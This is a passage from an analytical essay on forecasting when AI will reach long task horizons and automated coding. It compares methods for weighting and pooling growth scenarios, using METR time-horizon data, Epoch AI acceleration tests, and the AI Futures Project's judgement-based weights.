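Lifland and Jurkovic kept much of the range by putting an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months around their estimate of the doubling time. This interval implies a chance of about 22% that the doubling time is longer than seven months, but they did not assign that probability to a return of the long-run trend. A year later, Kokotajlo and Lifland made a similar judgement in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortening their median doubling times from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively.

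Averaging does more damage when it is applied to the curves. The weighted average of the three ratios, 0.9, 1 and 1.1, is 0.965. A single curve with that ratio has a median of 57 months, almost the same as the mixture's, but its 90th percentile is 107 months, compared with 146 for the mixture, because every run follows a curve that bends gently upward and none can slow down.

The forecaster can also average the dates, by averaging the components' 10th percentiles and then doing the same for every other percentile. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* calls this quantile averaging, or a Vincent average, and calls the mixture probability averaging. Both methods give the same mean in the three-curve example, but quantile averaging gives an 80% interval of 35 to 126 months instead of 25 to 146, because it moves the early and late dates towards a compromise between the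 regimes.

### Pooling on a logarithmic scale

Researchers often have to combine the views of several people, and here the laws of probability don't dictate a formula. According to *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*, the most widely used methods are linear and log-linear opinion pools. A linear pool is a mixture with people in place of regimes. A log-linear pool multiplies the probability densities, each raised to the power of its weight:

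f(t) ∝ f₁(t)^w₁ × f₂(t)^w₂ × f₃(t)^w₃.

The sign ∝ means the forecaster rescales the result so that the total probability is one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted average, which gives the method its name.

This pool gives a date high probability only if the date is reasonably likely under every regime. In the example, the pool's 80% interval is 31 to 111 months. Relative to its median, that is no wider than a single component's interval, so the pooled distribution shows none of the spread between regimes.

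A log-linear pool also assigns zero probability to a date if any one component does, however small that component's weight, because it multiplies the components together. A permanent plateau below the threshold assigns zero to every date, so including it at a weight of 1% would give every arrival date zero probability.

The choice of pool is more open when several people judge the same quantity. *Assessing uncertainty in sighting records*, a study of reported sightings of the Barbary lion, applied both pools to the same experts' judgements. The veto makes no sense for growth regimes, because AI arriving late under a slowdown does not rule out its arriving early if growth accelerates.

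### One continuous curvature parameter

The December 2025 AI Futures Model replaces the earlier choice among three curves with a single number, *d*, which serves the same purpose as the earlier ratio *r* and can take any value in a range. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, each doubling of the time horizon requires *d* times as many factors of ten of effective compute as the previous doubling.

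The old model's accelerating regime corresponds to *d* = 0.9 and has a weight of 45%. Lifland's median for *d* is now 0.92, and he told AXRP that he puts about 90% on superexponential growth and 10% on exponential or subexponential growth. The 90% isn't directly comparable with the old 45% because the categories have changed. Lifland explained that 0.99 counts as superexponential even though the effect has little time to build up. In the simplified arithmetic used here, a ratio of 0.99 cuts the steady curve's 73 months to 68, whereas 0.9 cuts them to 37.

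The table compares the methods using the same weights and the same uncertainty about the first doubling. The continuous version replaces the three ratios with a bell curve with the same mean (0.965) and standard deviation (0.065).

| Method | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of three curves | 25 months | 57 months | 146 months |
| Continuous range of curves | 25 months | 58 months | 140 months |
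| Quantile averaging | 35 months | 66 months | 126 months |
| Log-linear pool | 31 months | 58 months | 111 months |
| One curve with the average ratio | 30 months | 57 months | 107 months |

The continuous version comes very close to the mixture, and is itself a mixture with infinitely many components. The range of curvatures keeps the tails wide, and it makes little difference whether the curvatures take three values or vary smoothly. The risk is choosing too narrow a range. If *d* has a median of 0.92 and a bell-shaped distribution with 10% of its probability at 1 or above, the chance of a ratio of 1.1 or more is only about 0.2%, compared with 10% for a ratio of exactly 1.1 in the old model.

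A single parameter also limits how closely the curve can match a forecaster's beliefs. Lifland estimated how hard various increases in the time horizon would be, without checking what values of *d* his estimates implied. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied a *d* of about 0.93, while comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied about 0.7. He concluded that the model's curve bends too sharply at short horizons relative to long ones, but he kept it because he found no better function that was equally simple.

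Like the three curves it replaces, *d* has no plateau, so a forecaster who believes in a permanent ceiling has to add one as a separate component with its own weight.

### Regimes that switch on the way

In the April 2025 model, each run followed the same curve from start to finish. Lifland's May revision let acceleration begin partway through a run. In the time horizon model, the share of runs that accelerated from the beginning fell from 45% to 25%, but the probability of acceleration at long horizons rose above its old level.

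The table shows how the arrival date changes if acceleration starts later. It assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months and that, once acceleration begins, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Time horizon when acceleration begins | Time to reach 20,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 37 months |
| 4 hours | 51 months |
| 64 hours | 62 months |
| 1,024 hours | 70 months |
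| Never | 73 months |

Switching adds paths between the accelerating and steady curves. It also means that more runs can accelerate while fewer arrive early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25% of runs accelerate at the start, 10% at four hours, 15% at 64 hours and 15% at 1,024 hours. The total share that accelerates rises from 45% to 65%, but at these central values the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 falls from 45% to 25%, because a run that accelerates late has already spent most of its time growing steadily.

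Lifland found that the new schedule moved the time horizon model's median five months later and the RE-Bench model's median one month earlier. Both models had previously used the same probability of acceleration, but the new schedule gives a higher probability at longer horizons, and the RE-Bench model starts its extrapolation from a longer horizon.

These switches depend on what AI can do, whereas the slowdown in computing power that Lifland and Jurkovic assume starts on a fixed date, in 2029. It therefore delays only the slower paths, which stretches the right tail. On the steady curve with a doubling time of 2.5 months, AI reaches the threshold after 41 months, before the slowdown starts. With a doubling time of nine months, it would take 147 months without a slowdown, and about 248 if progress runs at half speed from January 2029.

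## What past data can and cannot say about the weights

Lifland set his weights of 45%, 45% and 10% by judgement. A forecaster could instead calculate weights statistically, by fitting each growth regime to METR's measurements and giving more weight to the regimes that fit better. Those measurements now cover models released over more than seven years. This method is limited because the regimes differ mostly in what happens after the measurements end.

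### A logistic curve before it bends

A logistic curve that has reached a fraction *f* of its ceiling still grows at (1 − f) times its initial rate, so its level falls behind an exponential only slowly. The ratio f/(1 − f) grows exactly exponentially along the curve, so it gives the value an exponential with the same start would have reached. The comparison below starts at 1% of the ceiling.

| Logistic curve, as a share of its ceiling | Exponential with the same start | Shortfall |
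|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | none |
| 5% | 5.2% | 4% |
| 10% | 11% | 9% |
| 25% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 99% | about half |

After a tenfold rise, the logistic curve is at 10% of its ceiling and the exponential is at 11%. METR (2026), a January note on the limits of time horizons, puts the error in its estimates at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models. The two curves don't differ by a factor of two until the logistic reaches half its ceiling. This takes a little over three doubling times from the 10% mark, or about 14 months if the horizon doubles every 131 days.

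Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this, because models' results on the tasks are correlated. But the forecaster also has to estimate the initial growth rate from the same points, and a slightly slower exponential will account for much of a 9% shortfall.

### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve (which they call a sigmoid) to METR's data and concluded that the data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used the 50% horizons of the 15 models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They estimated the curve's ceiling, steepness and midpoint from the data, and the best fit put the midpoint at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

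They also built a model with two components. It treats the time horizon as the product of a model's base capability and a boost from reasoning, meaning the gains from training models to think step by step before answering, which began with OpenAI's o1 models in September 2024:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

The bracket equals one for models without that training. Ge and colleagues tried sigmoids, exponentials, and splines (flexible curves made of joined polynomial pieces) for the growth of the two components. They compared every model's horizons with METR's estimates. The typical miss in the last column is the root mean squared error.

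| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two components, sigmoid | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two components, spline | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

Ge and colleagues say that the comparison, which the single sigmoid appears to win easily, isn't fair. They chose the sigmoid's parameters to minimise the error in minutes, whereas METR's line minimises the error in the logarithm of the horizon. GPT-2 had a horizon of two or three seconds and Codex Max one of 173 minutes. When the error is measured in minutes, missing Codex Max by 10% counts over 2,000 times as much as missing GPT-2 by a factor of ten, so the sigmoid's score depends almost entirely on the latest models. METR's 95% interval for Codex Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes, so the difference between typical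 misses of 5 and 18 minutes is small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements.

The midpoint of Ge and colleagues' logistic curve implies a ceiling of between three and four hours, though they don't state one. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which they put in June 2025. The best models on either side of that month were o3, at 94 minutes, and Grok 4, at 109.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the dataset, and METR first estimated its horizon at 289 minutes. The interval around that estimate started at 110 minutes, so this result alone did not rule out the sigmoid's ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, four days before the date on the paper, with a horizon of about twelve hours. By then METR had changed its tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same percentage would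 bring it to about five and a half hours, close to the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. By May the best models were too capable for METR's tasks to measure, and the single sigmoid was no longer credible.

The two-component version held up longer. With sigmoids for both components, it puts the midpoint for base capability in November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning on 6 June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially in METR's November measurements, which is evidence against a plateau that soon, although those measurements come from a different set of tasks.

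Ge and colleagues back the two-component model with a proof. If capability is the product of several sigmoids with staggered midpoints, it grows exponentially at first, then more slowly, and levels off after the last midpoint. The reason is that growth rates add when quantities multiply. With *k* equally steep components, each at a fraction fᵢ of its ceiling, the growth rate is proportional to

(1 − f₁) + (1 − f₂) + … + (1 − f_k).

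Every term shrinks over time, so growth can only slow unless a new component arrives. On this view, anyone who extends METR's trend line assumes that breakthroughs like reasoning will keep coming. Ge and colleagues leave it to experts in the field to estimate the chance of another breakthrough. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

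### Whether equal steps are equally hard

METR's method assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption in their October 2026 reanalysis. They estimated how hard each task was for AI from the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks, and let difficulty follow a flexible curve as the time humans take increased. The curve was close to a straight line on a log scale, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat.

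To test this, they divided METR's 79 families of similar tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their method did better than a version of METR's on all twelve measures. The estimates changed most for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of these moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the two methods give nearly the same estimates.

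Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential trend. Their model does not use release dates, so it has no built-in trend. When they plotted each AI's estimated ability in place of its time horizon, the rescaled points nearly matched METR's.

Their result matters more for interpreting the next bend in the trend than for the past trend. The tasks go up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether longer ones will get harder at the same pace. If METR's future tasks include another flat stretch, where difficulty rises little with length, steady improvement will look like acceleration while AI passes through it. A steep stretch, where difficulty rises quickly, would make steady improvement look like a slowdown. A forecaster who revised her weights after such a bend would be responding to the difficulty of the tasks rather than to a change in the pace of AI progress.

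The test runs also provide less data than you would expect from their number. If an AI's repeated attempts at the same task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The real figure is 83%, so a sixth attempt adds little to the first five. In its January revision, METR had also measured how long humans took on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

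### Tests for acceleration

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It analysed the 17 models released up to December 2025 that had set a new record on the index. It compared a single straight line with a line that changes slope once, trying 5,000 dates for the change. In the best fit, the rate rose on 8 April 2024 from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, or 1.85 times. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the change could have come any time from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI found a similar break in METR's data, a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

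This analysis scored the lines on the same data used to fit them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It fitted eight curves to the early data for each of four measures, scored them on later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main criterion was the error over the following six months. The measures were the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems.

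Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. WeirdML showed no speedup, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, or because it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results.

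Evidence that progress sped up in 2024 isn't necessarily evidence for the acceleration regime, in which doublings keep getting shorter. A single change of slope produces a new straight line, and a forecaster who extends it is assuming trend continuation at a faster rate. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI found that the index's record was still rising along the straight line it had followed since the first reasoning models, at 14 points a year compared with 6 for models without reasoning. However, several of the curves that keep bending upward also did well in the April test, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. None of the eight curves in the test has a ceiling, so the test can't compare a plateau with the alternatives.

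METR's shorter doubling times for recent years are ambiguous in the same way. Continuous acceleration would produce them, but so would a single change of slope in 2024, because a later starting date leaves out more of the slow period. The figures also depend on the tasks. When METR revised its task set in January, its estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. The revision made the trend steeper because it cut the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5. METR gives no interval for the 89-day figure.

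### One model above the line

A forecaster who waits for more data will still have to interpret it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about eight points higher than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. Gains of that size had previously taken about six months, and this one took two. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic estimated the speed-up by placing a break in the trend at different models. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, if the break is at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28, if it is one model later, at Opus 4.6.

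In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers four explanations. The score might be a fluke. Anthropic might have increased its training compute by an unusual amount, bringing future gains forward at a rate of increase that could not continue. Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. AI might also be acquiring general skills that make longer tasks progressively easier, or it might be speeding up Anthropic's research.

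One data point can't distinguish between these explanations, but they imply different results for the next few models. If the point was a fluke, those models should fall back to the old trend line. If it was a one-time gain, they should stay about four months ahead of the line, and if progress is really accelerating, their lead should grow.

Todd thought the jump was most likely a fluke or a one-time gain. He cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Todd reckons that a gain of this size would make overall AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, far too little to explain the jump. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate makes the research explanation more plausible than it looked in the spring.

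In early April, the 90% prediction interval for a new record on Epoch AI's index ran from about two and a half months behind the trend to almost four months ahead. Judging by that range, Mythos's lead of about four months on Anthropic's index was near the edge of what ordinary scatter would produce.

Someone looking for a slowdown could have seen one in that summer's scores. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 points on 9 June, and no model had beaten it by 1 September, when Epoch AI drew its data. The trend line had reached 165 by then, which left the record inside the interval but near its lower edge. By mid-November, two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

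### From fit to weights

Bayesian model averaging turns such evidence into weights. The forecaster starts with a weight for each regime, multiplies it by the probability that the regime gave to the data, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the data under the regime.

For a curve with adjustable parameters, the probability of the past data is an average over all the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand, not just the best-fitting ones. A flexible curve could also have fitted many other datasets, which lowers the probability it gives to the actual one. When the average is hard to calculate, statisticians often approximate it with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures the fit and adds a penalty for each parameter.

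In Epoch AI's first test, the BIC was 50.4 for the single line and 47.0 for the line with a break. Epoch AI converts the difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, so the data were 5.7 times as probable under the broken line. For example, a forecaster who initially gave the break a 50% probability would raise it to 85%, and one who started at 20% would raise it to 59%.

The result also depends on the penalty for extra parameters. Epoch AI also used the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes each extra parameter less than BIC does here, and got a ratio of 13.5. Treated the same way, that ratio would raise the weight on the break from 50% to 93%. When Epoch AI drew 2,000 random resamples of the record-setting models, the broken line had the better BIC in only about 80% of them.

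*Stacking* ignores prior weights and looks for the mixture that would have forecast best. The forecaster sets some data aside, fits each curve to the rest, and records the probability that each curve gave to the results she set aside. She then chooses the weights that maximise

Σ log(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …),

where p₁ is the probability that the first curve gave to one of those results and the sum covers all of them.

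Suppose curve A gives twice as much probability as curve B to six results out of ten, and half as much to the other four. Model averaging, starting from equal weights, multiplies six factors of two by four factors of a half, giving odds of four to one, or 80% for A. Stacking also gives 80%. With 100 results and the same 60–40 split, stacking still gives 80%, but the odds under model averaging become 2²⁰, about a million to one. The methods differ because model averaging assumes that one of the curves is correct and that enough data will show which, while stacking treats both as imperfect and keeps the mix that predicted the results best.

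Stacking is probably safer for AI trends, since no simple curve is likely to be exactly right. For a forecast, the results set aside for testing have to be later than the data used for fitting, as in Epoch AI's April test. Weights from such a test reflect how well the curves predict the next six months. A forecaster in 2026 who wants to know about 2030 would need to test the curves over four years, but METR's record does not contain two separate four-year periods.

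### Curves that share a past

Bayesian model averaging can also show how little an early reading reveals about a ceiling. Suppose METR's factor of two is a 95% interval, errors are normally distributed on a log scale, and a new reading falls exactly on the exponential line. If the logistic curve is at 10% of its ceiling by then, the reading raises the odds on the exponential by less than 4%. If the curve is at half its ceiling, the reading raises those odds more than sixfold.

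Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, made this kind of comparison with METR's results. He fitted four curves for the growth of AI's ability, on a scale where a straight line means exponential growth in the time horizon, and scored them by how well they predicted results left out of the fit. All four scored about equally well, but they gave very different dates for when the 50% horizon would reach one month and when it would reach 125 years. Moss links the 125-year threshold to the AI Futures Project's automated coder.

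| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The data did have some influence, because the power law could have bent either way and the fit favoured an upward bend over a slowdown. A commenter who works with METR's data thought the full record since 2019 would favour the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law, but the scores stayed close when Moss added the older models. He also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but the data barely changed his initial estimate of that date.

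In an extreme case, one scenario has steady exponential growth and another has identical growth until 2028, then none. Both give the same probability to every measurement made before 2028, so the Bayes factor between them is one, however many models METR tests by then and however precisely it measures them. Bayesian model averaging therefore leaves their relative weights where the prior put them. Stacking can't determine those weights either, because the two curves make identical forecasts for that period and any split between them gets the same score.

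The statistical error bars on a fitted curve leave out much of the uncertainty. *Selecting fitted models under epistemic uncertainty*, a 2024 paper on comparing models, lists several causes: too few samples, a model of the wrong form, parameters that the data can't determine, and a process that changes over time. Forecasts of the time horizon face all of them. There are few leading AI models, there is no reason to expect an exact exponential or logistic, and early data barely constrain the estimate of the ceiling. The process also changed when companies began training models to reason.

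Past data are more useful for choosing the current doubling time and for ruling out ceilings close to what AI can already do. If the longest horizon so far is 16 hours and a shortfall is detectable only once it reaches a factor of two, an unbroken trend rules out ceilings up to about 32 hours. A forecaster who had spread her plateau weight evenly over the ten doublings between 16 hours and Lifland's 20,000 hours could then remove about a tenth of it. The remaining weight would depend on her reasons for expecting a ceiling.

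## How modellers choose weights by judgement

METR's data narrow the range of current doubling times and rule out some ceilings, but forecasters must set most of the weights by judgement. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic each assigned probabilities to three possible shapes for the time horizon trend, before accounting for any speed-up from automated research.

| | Steady | Accelerating | Slowing |
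|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Jurkovic | 50% | 40% | 10% |

Neither of them calculated these weights. They gave several reasons for acceleration and one possible reason for slowdown. They assigned the remaining weight to the steady curve, which continues the trend, and none to a plateau.

### Recent doubling times

The modellers' only data-based reason for raising the weight on acceleration was the gap between the long-run doubling time of seven months and the 3.5 months seen since 2024. They had already used the faster figure to shorten the model's doubling time to 4.5 months. Using it again is defensible, because an accelerating trend would justify both changes. But if the fast period was temporary, it distorted both the doubling time and the weight.

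GPT-5, released in August 2025, didn't settle the matter. Its 80% horizon was 26 minutes, up from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15. That implies a doubling time of about seven months counting from Claude's release in February, but about five counting from April, when the simulations start. By April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, newer models had stayed on the faster trend. This makes a temporary spurt less likely, but a steady trend at the faster rate explains it as well as acceleration does. In its reply to titotal in late 2025, the AI Futures Project had already agreed that the recent speed-up was not strong evidence, and said it relied more on conceptual arguments.

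### Whether long tasks get easier to lengthen

One of those arguments is that, for people, two-month tasks are only a little harder than one-month tasks, while two-day tasks are a good deal harder than one-day tasks. Under the model's 10% rule, going from one working month to two takes 63% as long as going from one working day to two. Lifland and Jurkovic weren't sure the argument applied to AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

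titotal doubted that it held even for people. An amateur can get through a week-long coding job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long job calls for someone with years of experience. AI also has far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

Lifland argued in the reply that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks depends mostly on specialised knowledge, whereas going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks depends mostly on skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. These skills resemble one another more than pieces of specialised knowledge do, so Lifland expects them to improve together and therefore more suddenly.

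He also wrote that he expected substantial acceleration to begin somewhere between horizons of weeks and months. On that view, the argument supports a curve that is steady at first and accelerates later. It gives much less support to the April 2025 model, in which the accelerating runs sped up from a horizon of 15 minutes.

titotal raised another difficulty about the far end of the curve. With Lifland's central values, the horizon grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, without any help from automated research. A company could hardly add much computing power, data or staff in five weeks, and it would have to train a new model as well. This is a serious problem for the formula, but it affects few of the forecast dates, because Lifland's central requirement is ten years and the top of his 80% interval is 1,200.

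### An eventual unlimited horizon

The other conceptual argument is that a sufficiently capable AI would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned this argument only in a footnote, saying it was unclear how much it mattered over the range they were forecasting. By the end of the year it was the first of the project's two main arguments.

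The later version describes three ways such an AI's success rate could change as tasks get longer. It might rise, because the project's definition allows the AI more time and computing power on longer tasks. It might fall but level off above 80%, or drop below 80% only for tasks of enormous length. The 80% horizon is infinite in the first two cases and finite in the last. Lifland considers a finite horizon substantially less likely but still possible.

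He supports this with a thought experiment about human coders working 100 times faster. In the time an ordinary coder needs for one attempt at a task, they could make 100. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and they can recognise a success, their chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^100.

The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts passes 80% once *p*, the chance of success on each attempt, reaches 1.6%. A coder who succeeds on one attempt in 50 would therefore have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. But the formula assumes that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. A coder who lacks some necessary piece of knowledge may fail all 100 times, and METR's repeated runs of AI on the same task usually end in all successes or all failures.

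Even if the argument is right about the end of the curve, it doesn't show when growth starts to accelerate. Lifland calls it conceivable that growth stays close to exponential until just before the end. He also sketches an argument for the case where the horizon stays finite. Suppose other methods, such as extrapolating revenue, predict superintelligence by a certain date, and a superintelligent AI would have a horizon of a million years. If no steady trend that fits the past reaches that horizon by that date, growth must accelerate. But the weight on acceleration can then be no more reliable than the separate forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

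### The argument they withdrew

A footnote to the April forecast gave another reason to expect acceleration. OpenAI had reportedly released GPT-4 seven months after finishing its main training, while xAI released Grok 3 after about one month. Lifland and Jurkovic thought allowing for this shrinking delay would shift the trend further towards acceleration.

titotal pointed out that it would do the opposite. Two models released 24 months apart, with those delays, would have finished training 30 months apart. The same progress would have taken longer than the release dates suggest, and the recent trend would look slower. Lifland agreed, and in December 2025 he and Jurkovic marked the argument as mistaken.

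By then the project had dropped one of its arguments for acceleration and played down another. It still concluded that acceleration should have been given more than 45%, because it had worked out the two conceptual arguments in more detail and found them stronger. That position is coherent, but it shows that the weight was only loosely based on the published reasons, since a reader in April 2025 who disregarded the faulty footnote would have lowered it.

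### The case for slowdown

The only reason Lifland and Jurkovic suggested for a slowdown was that each longer horizon might require a large amount of training on tasks of that length. Month-long tasks are slow to practise on and give infrequent feedback on whether an approach worked, so each doubling of the horizon could take more training than the last. Doublings should get easier instead if what AI learns on day-long tasks carries over to month-long ones, as in the argument about planning skills.

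Slowing curves also fit past data poorly, since growth in the measured horizon has, if anything, sped up. Lifland hadn't considered this when he chose a weight of 10%. The project doesn't treat the poor fit as strong evidence against slowdown, or the recent speed-up as strong evidence for acceleration, because there are too few data points.

The 10% covers only a slowdown in how the horizon responds to progress in general. The model handles slower growth in computing power separately and leaves out the possibility that further progress requires a new idea. An AI safety researcher who commented on the project's reply gave a more than 50% chance that superintelligence needs at least one more breakthrough in the underlying models. In a mixture, that view would be a component with over half the weight and a long, very uncertain wait for the breakthrough.

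### Weights on methods

A forecaster with several methods for estimating the same date can also weight the methods' forecasts and combine them, as she would with growth regimes. Each forecast can itself be a mixture of regimes, so there can be two layers of weights, one on the regimes within each method and one on the methods.

In May 2025 Lifland said he put significantly more weight on the RE-Bench model than on the time horizon model, but he gave no number. In August 2026 he, Kokotajlo and Halstead each assigned explicit weights to three methods of forecasting the automated coder milestone. AI reaches this milestone when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

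The AI Futures Project had come to see large weaknesses in the time horizon method. Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The project therefore added a method based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the project extrapolates uplift minus one.

In a simple version with Kokotajlo's estimates, uplift is 2 now and has to reach 20, and uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

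The choice of curve matters much less here. The wait would be 18 months if each doubling took 10% less time than the last, and 25 months if each took 10% more. The estimates for the time horizon varied more because reaching Lifland's threshold took 16 doublings. They were 37 months with shrinking doubling times, 73 with constant ones and 168 with lengthening ones.

Uplift is harder to measure, though. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in an internal survey. The wait would have been 33 months if Kokotajlo had started from 1.2, and 13 months if he had started from 4.

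Kokotajlo's doubling time also relies on surveys of Anthropic's employees, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean, so they aren't strictly comparable. Taken at face value, they imply a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo raised this to about 3.5 months because the later survey concerned an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then to five, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the doubling time was longer.

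The remaining method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the authors guess how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. Eight months earlier, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), revenue had influenced only their final judgement. They noted then that every earlier technology sector to grow this fast had eventually levelled off. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the authors expect this growth to slow soon and use a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year. Readers objected that wider adoption and generous financing could keep revenue rising even if capability stopped improving.

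All three authors give uplift the most weight, because its target is clearer and its growth seems closer to exponential. Kokotajlo gives it 49.9%, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's post that quotes the forecast website, which leaves about half for time horizon and revenue. In the full model, which includes research automation, his uplift method has a median of October 2027.

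His three methods gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident and means that his weights on the methods hardly affect his median. But this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because one person chose the inputs to all three methods and they all use the same model of how fast AI progresses. An error in that model would shift all three dates together. The authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results first.

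### Epoch AI's weights on published models

Epoch AI had done a similar exercise with other people's models, using forecasts available by late 2022. Eight of its staff judged how likely each of five models was to be essentially right about when transformative AI would arrive. Transformative AI roughly means AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did.

| Model | What it extrapolates from | Weight | Range among staff | Median arrival |
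|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Computation in brains and evolution | 50% | 14–83% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | Years of AI research without success | 28% | 8–50% | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions | Past changes in economic growth | 16% | 4–29% | After 2100 |
| Insights | Rate of important discoveries | 3% | 0–15% | After 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | Progress towards simulating a brain | 3% | 0–7% | 2064 |

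The weighted mixture had a median of 2089 and a 90th percentile of 3022. Epoch AI warned that the results were sensitive to the weights, and even more so to the method of combining the models. The same five models give about a 41% chance of transformative AI by 2050 with the weights of the person who most favoured biological anchors, and 16% with the weights of the person who least favoured it.

Epoch AI's staff also weighted five judgement-based forecasts, including one from a survey of AI researchers and one from a team of forecasters called Samotsvety. Epoch AI combined the five using a geometric mean of odds, a relative of the log-linear pool, because each forecast already reflected everything its makers knew. The combined forecast had a median of 2045, which is 44 years earlier than the median from the models. Epoch AI inferred that the forecasters used information or reasoning that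 none of the models contained.

The justification for mixing the models was that each weight is the probability that one model's assumptions are true. This works for growth regimes, because only one can be true. It works less well for methods, because the time horizon and uplift methods could both be roughly right or both be wrong. Weights that sum to one assign no probability to every method on the list being wrong.

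### The all-things-considered forecast

As a last step, forecasters adjust the model's output for whatever they think the model leaves out. The result is their *all-things-considered* forecast. In April 2025, Lifland's two models had medians of August 2027 and December 2028, but his final median was 2030, mostly because he expected unmodelled factors to cause more delay than speed-up.

In August 2026 Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. He thought some of the model's omissions pointed towards an earlier date. Early results suggested that AI was already as good as human experts at judging which research ideas would work, and he expected companies to spend more on computing power than the model assumed. But uplift might stall if companies couldn't trust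 AI enough to use its full ability. He also allowed for unknown problems, which he thought should make the median later.

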